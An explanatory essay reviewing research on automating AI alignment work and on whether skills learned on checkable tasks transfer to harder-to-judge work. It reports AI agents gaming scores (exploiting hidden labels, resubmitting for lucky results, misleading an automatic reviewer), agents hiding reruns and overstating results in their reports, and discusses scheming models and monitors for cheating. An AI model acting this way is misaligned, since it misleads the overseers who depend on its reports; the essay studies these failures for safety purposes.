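The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others kept the luckiest of many random training runs, or used changes in the score to work out some of the hidden labels. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block the old ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

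The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Their standard safeguard was to include test questions that were harder or came from different sources, where they expected shortcuts to fail, but some shortcuts in mathematics and code worked on those questions too. Testing a method on a completely different task is a better safeguard, so the transfer results are better evidence of whether a method works than the 0.97 is.

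### The August experiment

PGR is a single number measured on an artificial problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten known failures that are closer to what alignment teams work on every day, including deception, inventing facts, leaking private information and sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

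Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper describing a method, and submitted its code to an automatic reviewer. If the reviewer approved, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use any test data.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

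share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the product of the shares. A method that closes 40% of the gap on each benchmark scores 40%. One that closes 80%, 40% and 0% has the same ordinary average but scores zero. An agent therefore couldn't score well by exploiting one badly designed benchmark and ignoring the rest.

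Scores rose on all ten failures, and the top method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. Some of these unseen benchmarks differed much more than others from the ones the agents had optimised for. The one for following malicious instructions hidden in data tested an agent using tools instead of text problems, which is a demanding change. The one for power-seeking was another set of games from a benchmark the agents had already optimised for. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

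The researchers then chose one leading method per failure and applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains remained. They also tested each chosen method with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents new scenarios and talks with the model under test, and a judge scores the worst behaviour it sees. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length. Since nobody had selected methods by their Petri scores, these results are the best evidence in the study that the agents had changed the models' behaviour and not just their benchmark results.

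### What the training cost

A model that refuses every request will never help a criminal, but it is useless. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, skill at mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

This check could detect only large losses. With 200 test prompts, a method usually passed unless the instruction-following score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. The blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reports that the winning method lowered this score for all ten failures, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if training had no real effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would drop only about once in a thousand times.

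A larger test would easily fix this weakness. Chen and colleagues also point out that they measured only three kinds of ability, so the methods may have damaged others. They did not test whether the improvements would last through further training on other tasks, which commercial models usually receive.

### The agents and the researchers

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the study's team then carried out. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

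The people had one attempt and never saw a result, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 that were scored. So Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. It is better evidence about the value of fast feedback than about who has better ideas. On deception, the best human and agent ideas were nearly the same. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure to lie as it gave without that pressure.

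Thirty new runs started from the human ideas, and their results were similar to those of 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents in both groups had read the same human research, so this doesn't show that human ideas are worthless. For sycophancy, 98% of all the agents' methods were versions of one published approach.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, an agent imitated the format of a benchmark or misled the automatic reviewer about what its training data contained. The monitor detected no cheating in the winning methods, but the true rate across all methods may be higher than 2.4%.

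In a final trial, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, their version scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model, using only about 2,400 training examples. But the agents were optimising for the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

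### The argument that alignment is hard to automate

In May 2026, between the two experiments, four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute published *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to make the next one safe. At every step, somebody must produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next system is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if every agent is honestly trying to help.

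Their argument starts from Leike's distinction between crisp tasks, which have a clear test of success, and fuzzy tasks, which don't. Raising the PGR is a crisp task. On a fuzzy task, experts may disagree about the answer. Some fuzzy tasks, such as recognising a bus in a picture, cause little trouble because people judge them reliably. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted with little evidence that light travelled through an invisible "aether".

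Alignment has many tasks of this kind because researchers must rely on proxies. They can measure how often a model lies in a test, but they must then judge what the result implies about a more capable model with real responsibilities. They may also have to combine that result with hundreds of others.

The institute's researchers expect the errors in AI-written research to be harder to find than those in human research, partly because training favours work that reviewers approve. Suppose a model's papers contain 100 errors, of which reviewers can spot 90. If training removes those 90, the papers are much better, but reviewers can't spot the other 10, so their approval is very weak evidence that a paper is correct.

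AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", and the model under test could infer from the name that it is being tested. Agents can also write more papers than people can review carefully, and later papers may depend on ideas that people can't follow.

Correct papers can still add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming. It then reads ten papers, each with findings that are twice as likely if the model is safe than if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is still a 10% chance that this theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, and an eleventh paper based on the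 same theory would barely change it.

Correlated evidence is also a problem for debate between AI systems and for other methods that divide a hard question into easier ones. These methods work best when the answer follows logically from the answers to the easier questions. A safety assessment instead has to combine many uncertain judgments, and the institute's researchers know of no method that does this satisfactorily when the uncertainties are correlated.

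### Tasks that are unsafe to verify

Scientists also make many errors of judgment, but later experiments often correct them. A wrong safety assessment may lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, explains this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but the drug may kill them. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may not predict its effects in people.

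Other AI research has many useful options between these extremes. A team that wants a model to make money can score it on imaginary trades and then on real ones with a small account. Someone with an idea for making models more capable can train a model using it and see whether benchmark scores improve. These are fairly direct tests, and a bad result usually costs only money. For alignment, the direct test would be to give a highly capable system real power, and a bad result might be irreversible.

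If agents can improve AI capabilities quickly but get only slow or indirect feedback on alignment, safety research could therefore fall behind even though alignment is solvable. Chen and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own method. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour, but some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days.

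How serious this is depends partly on how gradually AI improves. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, what researchers learn from one will probably apply to the next. One reader replied to Griffin that progress has so far been rapid but continuous. Griffin agrees that this is one of the main points in dispute.

### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had addressed many of these worries a year earlier in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, which divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, the main question is whether a score improved. In normal science, researchers ask whether an experiment was sound, what a hypothesis predicts and whether it fits the data. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they can't test a claim by the time they need to judge it, so they rely on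 thought and argument alone.

Much alignment research is normal science. For example, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether other people can find it, or check whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging work like this. Experiments on AI models are also unusually fast, and researchers can inspect every part of the model, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. Carlsmith worries most about evaluating conceptual research, because experts in such fields disagree for so long.

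The most interesting part of the reply is that automating the empirical work could make conceptual work easier to judge. Carlsmith suggests several experiments that a large team of AI researchers could run:

- Keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results.
- Put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI help let them notice.
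- Train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones that people can still check, and use the results to predict how it will do on problems that they can't.

Each of these has a known answer that the researchers hide from the people or models they are testing, so nobody has to settle a deep philosophical question first. If a method of checking works in many such cases, that is some reason to trust it when nobody knows the answer.

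Carlsmith also points out that people seldom judge a piece of work without considering who produced it. A detective may believe a detailed and consistent alibi because the suspect seems unable to invent one, but the same alibi from a brilliant liar would be much less convincing. Evidence about an AI system's behavior and internal workings can therefore help people decide how far to trust research they can't fully check.

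This reply has limits, which Carlsmith mostly accepts. A scheming model could behave well on the problems people can check and badly on the rest. Moving from checkable problems to uncheckable ones also requires judging how similar they are, which is one of the fuzzy tasks that worry the institute's researchers. And Carlsmith agrees that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine very different kinds of evidence.

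Another possible reply is that a team that knows AI-written papers are unreliable can allow for hidden errors by giving each paper less weight. It would learn much less than it would from the same number of reliable papers, but slow progress is safer than false confidence. The right discount is hard to choose, though, because nobody can count the errors that reviewers missed. A company racing its competitors would also be tempted to choose a small one.

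### Which claims the experiments test

The two experiments show fairly clearly that current agents can do useful alignment research quickly when people supply a good score and feedback that is easy to get. This supports the part of Carlsmith's argument about scores. It also gives some support to the part about normal science, because the agents had to design experiments and interpret the results.

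The experiments also contain small examples of what the institute's researchers predict. In April, some shortcuts passed the tests meant to expose them. In August, the check eliminated methods that badly damaged instruction-following, so the winners could only be methods whose damage was too small for it to detect. The researchers found these problems using true labels, extra measurements or a close reading of the agents' work. But the institute's main concern is errors that nobody finds, and neither experiment can show how common those are.

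People also made the most difficult judgments. They decided that PGR was worth improving and chose the ten failures. They read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each August benchmark before accepting it. The agents never had to decide whether a benchmark mattered or whether the evidence as a whole showed that a model was safe to release. The institute's researchers expect agents to take over these decisions later. If an agent then designed a flawed measure, the flaw would affect all the research that relied on it.

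The study also did not really test for correlated evidence, because it did not measure how often the different checks failed together. In August, Claude models proposed the methods, reviewed the code, looked for cheating, and carried out and judged the Petri audits, so a blind spot common to Claude models could have affected every step. The benchmarks scored by fixed rules give some protection against this.

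The experiments were also designed so that testing a method was safe, since a failed method only wasted some computing time on a small model. Calculating PGR requires true labels that somebody already has, and people supervising a system that knows more than they do would often have none.

Carlsmith's claim that automated experiments will make conceptual research easier to judge also remains unresolved. Anthropic says it chose to study weak-to-strong supervision partly because a method that worked widely might help people train models to evaluate fuzzier work. Such a method could have provided an example of what Carlsmith describes, but the production trial found no clear gain, and nobody in either study applied the methods to a conceptual task.

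Carlsmith and the institute's researchers largely agree on what to try next. The institute's researchers propose tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, and finished research projects too recent for a model to have seen. They also suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Counting the errors that get through would give a direct estimate of how much such a review misses. That estimate could still be too low, because planted errors may be easier to find than those a model still makes after long training to satisfy reviewers.

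## Whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over to other work

Building a trustworthy verifier for every kind of work would take enormous effort, and for some kinds nobody knows how to build one. The alternative is to train a model on tasks that are easy to check and rely on what it learns to help with other work. A model that has fixed thousands of software bugs may have learned to plan, notice when an approach is failing and try another. Those habits would also help with a legal dispute, but fixing bugs would not teach the model which arguments persuade a judge.

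*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes the hope that skill will carry over from checkable tasks to other work as the big research bet of the leading AI companies. The companies train models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of simulated settings and expect a general problem solver to emerge. Patel considers it an open question whether the skill will carry over that far. The companies spend billions of dollars on these settings, which may mean that they don't expect much transfer, since a model that generalised perfectly would need only a few. They might also spend that much while expecting a fair amount of transfer, because practising a task directly is usually the quickest way to improve at it.

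### What would count as evidence

Researchers could test whether training on mathematics and code improves a model's legal advice by comparing three copies of the model. The first would get no further training, the second would train only on mathematics and code, and the third would train on legal tasks graded against rubrics. Lawyers would then grade advice from all three without knowing which copy wrote it. If the first copy scored 40, the second 46 and the third 60, transfer from mathematics and code would have added 6 points, compared with 20 from direct training on law.

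The lawyers would need time to check the advice properly, because training can make answers longer and more confident without making them better. Repeating the experiment with different amounts of training on mathematics and code would also help. If the legal score rises with the amount of training, luck becomes a less likely explanation.

A benchmark trend doesn't include such a comparison. Between one model and the next, a company may improve pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), add checkable tasks, buy tasks built by legal experts and train against more rubrics. If the legal score then rises from 40 to 66, the chart doesn't show which change was responsible. Scores in mathematics and law could rise together without any transfer between the two subjects, because better pretraining helps with both.

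Some of the experiments described earlier include a proper comparison. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained small models only to judge mathematics solutions, and the models became about as good at solving problems as copies trained to solve them. Qi and colleagues trained a model on logic puzzles about two or three people, and it improved on puzzles about six to eight. In both cases the skill carried over between closely related tasks with exact answers, which are much more alike than coding and legal advice.

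### The claim that all abilities rise together

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that every capability the company could measure "has so far followed the same curve", including what it called "squishier" abilities, such as writing good code and succeeding at open-ended tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that hard-to-check abilities gain less from training and may level off at a lower level.

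In coding sessions by Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the tasks classed as most open-ended rose by 50 percentage points over six months, to 76% in May 2026. But "open-ended" here refers more to the instructions than to how the result is checked. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the cause, then confirmed a fix. Nobody had told Claude how to do this, but it was easy to check whether the jobs still crashed.

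A Claude model also judged whether each session had succeeded, based on whether the agent clearly completed the user's tasks without needing correction. Some of these successes may be false positives, because an engineer who missed a fault would not have corrected it.

A second measurement comes closer to testing judgment. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took a detour that set the work back. It showed various models only what had happened before the detour and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. By April 2026, the figure for Claude Mythos Preview was 64%.

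Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's decision could have been better, so, as it acknowledges, these figures don't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers. The comparison between models is fairer because they all faced the same 129 moments, though a newer model might score higher partly because its suggestions appeal more to a Claude judge.

Progress was much larger on a task with an exact score. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small training program run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up. A speed-up and a preference rate have different units, so nobody can tell from these numbers alone whether the two follow "the same curve". Anthropic also says large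 gaps remain between Claude and people in choosing which goals to pursue.

Anthropic's observation and Ord's prediction could both be right. Suppose two abilities start with scores of 5% and follow S-shaped curves with the same early growth rate, but one levels off at 90% and the other at 45%. If the scores nearly double in the first period, they reach about 9.5% and 9%, which are too close to distinguish reliably with a noisy benchmark. After six periods they are at 71% and 40%. So early data can't rule out a lower ceiling for hard-to-check work.

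### Trends in work that people judge

In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This rise is hard to reconcile with the view that AI improves only where a computer can check the answer.

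Performance on freelance projects is much weaker evidence of transfer, because companies may have trained their models directly on similar projects. Each project also comes with a client's brief, a partial specification that a task like choosing a research direction lacks.

The evaluation organisation METR found less progress on work that is hard to check. METR rates a model by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete, and that time had been doubling about every four months. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked models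 to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A model can be worse at harder-to-check tasks and still be improving at them quickly. This is the main point of *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026), which estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on such tasks. One of its examples is a benchmark in which experts and models score the same set of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. The models' scores have moved steadily closer to the experts' and will match them in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues. On a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November.

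Todd also cites a test of "research taste", in which a model designs experiments to improve some outcome, such as a fine-tuned model's performance on a task. A model with better taste needs less computing power to reach the same result. Progress on this test sped up around the start of 2026.

These examples are good evidence that AI is improving at more than mathematics and code. But each benchmark lets a computer score at least part of an ability that is hard to check. For instance, once experts have scored a thousand arguments, a program can check how closely a model agrees with them, and a company could train a model on similar data. Also, a model that agrees with experts about arguments may not be able to invent good ones.

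Sales are an even less direct measure of quality. Todd reports that about 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated and that these books earn about 10% of revenue. So on average they earn less than half as much per book as the rest, though they might still be profitable because they cost so little to write.

Todd gives two reasons to expect further progress. The first is that AI generalises from more checkable tasks to less checkable ones, and the second is that the usual training methods still work on less checkable tasks but take longer. Only the first is transfer, and the benchmark trends would look much the same if most of the progress came from training directly on the less checkable tasks.

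Reports from inside AI companies suggest that much of the skill models show on benchmarks doesn't carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of task models can complete 80% of the time with what OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. The benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

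Naam estimates the benchmark side of this comparison by converting a general capability score into a task length. Internal work may also depend on things nobody has written down for the model, which would lower its success rate even if its skills transferred perfectly. These points don't explain as easily why OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark extrapolations predicted. That slower growth fits Ord's view better than the idea of a single curve.

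### Rediscovering a published method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an AI agent can carry out a whole research project in machine learning. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first version, which is based on a recent paper about Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two agents that had never seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The researchers compared the agents' results with the paper's.

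Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO, apparently by copying earlier methods Sol had access to. The method also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only legitimate gains, the figure was 15%.

Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's report didn't mention its own at all. Both reports also described the new methods at length without making clear that these methods did little or were based on existing work.

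Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so the task no longer tested whether they could come up with the idea themselves. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, though its report didn't mention this. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text of the paper. So the idea was hard to implement as well as to find.

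This is one task based on one paper, and it may be harder than it sounds. Owen and Bye chose a paper whose method had worked, while many human projects fail and never become papers. A human team with the same budget and no knowledge of SDPO might also have found nothing. Owen and Bye expect rapid progress and plan to repeat the test with other papers.

The division between checkable and uncheckable work also doesn't fully explain the result. InnovationEval has a numerical score that the agents could measure themselves, so the lack of a check can't explain why they failed. A more likely obstacle is that testing each idea requires a training run that uses a lot of compute. The agents in Anthropic's automated-researcher studies did much better on problems where they could test many ideas with little compute.

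### Work that looks better than it is

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had described similar behaviour in its April 2026 publication *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Greenblatt had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects. The models often overstated what they had achieved, failed to mention problems, or stopped early and said they had finished. This happened mainly on large tasks, tasks outside ordinary software engineering, and tasks that a program could not easily check.

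In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and test several variations. It often skipped substantial parts without saying so. These tended to be parts where a failure would have been obvious but a program could not easily check whether the work was done. When Greenblatt asked a model directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically answered immediately that it had not.

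Having a second copy of the model review the work helped in simple cases. In harder ones, a misleading report sometimes convinced the reviewer, even when Greenblatt had told it to look for the kind of cheating that had occurred. Runs that cheated achieved less but looked better, so a higher score from the reviewer might not mean more progress.

Greenblatt suspects that training caused much of this. If a grader can't easily tell whether an answer is complete, a model may score higher by quietly leaving out a difficult part than by attempting it and visibly failing. A model that learned this habit in training could then do the same on a user's project. Ways of satisfying a weak grader may therefore carry over from training along with useful skills.

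These observations come from one person, the models are no longer the newest, and Greenblatt's way of using them makes such problems more common. But Epoch AI found the same kind of misleading reports in later models from two companies. In April, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like Greenblatt's own, but thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer may not be much easier than producing it.

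Overstatement also makes transfer harder to measure. If a model learns to write convincing reports from training on code, its scores on other work will rise wherever graders rely on the report. In an experiment like the one with the lawyers, the graders would have to examine the work itself.

### Attempts too poor to grade

A count of successes can also hide progress, as in the August 2026 test of twelve models mentioned earlier. The models had to reproduce Irving and colleagues' debate game with handwritten digits. A correct program has to train the judge and then run a game in which one player argues for the true digit and the other for a false one.

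GPT-3 went wrong almost immediately, and GPT-4 built neither half correctly. Attempts by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly right but had subtle errors. In one, a missing minus sign on the liar's turns made the two opponents cooperate. Most attempts from GPT-5 onwards reproduced the experiment, including all three by GPT-5.6. Counting only successes would show a sudden jump at GPT-5, even though the programs had been getting closer to correct for years.

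This matters for training as well as measurement, because a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts earn the same reward. Partial credit for each of the test's fourteen requirements would help only if some attempts met more of them than others, and the earliest attempts hardly differed. The requirements became useful once models could write partly correct programs, so the task had looked uncheckable because the early attempts were poor.

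AI may be making progress of this kind even though METR found that no AI-designed evaluation was useful. If each new model's designs are better but still not good enough to use, the number of useful designs stays at zero until a model produces one that is.

The example is a single task, so it can't show how often this happens. The same person wrote the requirements and graded the results, and most of the task is programming. The original experiment had been public since 2018, so newer models may have seen more about it in training. Writing the list of requirements was also possible only because somebody already knew what a correct program looked like. Nobody could write a similarly reliable list for a good new research direction.

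### Tasks that are hard to repeat

Even an easily checked result may not be enough for training. Patel points out that it is easy to check whether an AI agent has ordered the right item from an online shop, yet AI had improved much more slowly at using ordinary websites and applications than at coding. He argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point.

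A company can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project with a missing feature, but if it sent a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, Amazon would detect and block them. The company could build imitations of Amazon, Gmail and other services, but this takes a lot of work. Wei's conditions are mostly about what makes a good check, while Patel's is about how easily a model can try again.

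The slow progress may have other causes. Pretraining data contains much less good visual material than text, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens, the small units of data that models process. Patel mentions both causes but thinks people underrate the lack of repetition. If he is right, the slow progress is also some evidence against very strong transfer, since skill at coding did not quickly make up for the lack of practice with websites.

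Better imitations may solve this problem for websites, and AI can help build them. Patel doubts that anyone could do the same for building a company, winning an election or arguing a court case. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun the same election a thousand times with small changes to find out which decision mattered. People can learn from a few such experiences, but current training methods need far more.

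Patel proposes that models learn from the work they do after release. One method trains a model to predict what a copy of itself would do after a long session on the same job. This passes on what the copy learned without an automatic check of the outcome, but it helps only if the copy learned the right things. A more speculative method would have the model build a simulation of its job and practise there, where mistakes would do no harm, though the practice would be only as good as the simulation.

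Some early evidence suggests that models are getting better at learning from a few attempts. Epoch AI tests this by having them play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, several times. In July 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported little evidence that models improved. Since then, Claude Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models have become the first to improve substantially over ten games, according to Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*.

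Ten games is very little practice compared with the thousands of attempts in ordinary training, so this result weakens Patel's objection somewhat. But a board game has fixed rules, and a player who loses can play again and see the result within hours. A company founder who makes a bad decision may not see the result for years, and may never know which decision caused it.
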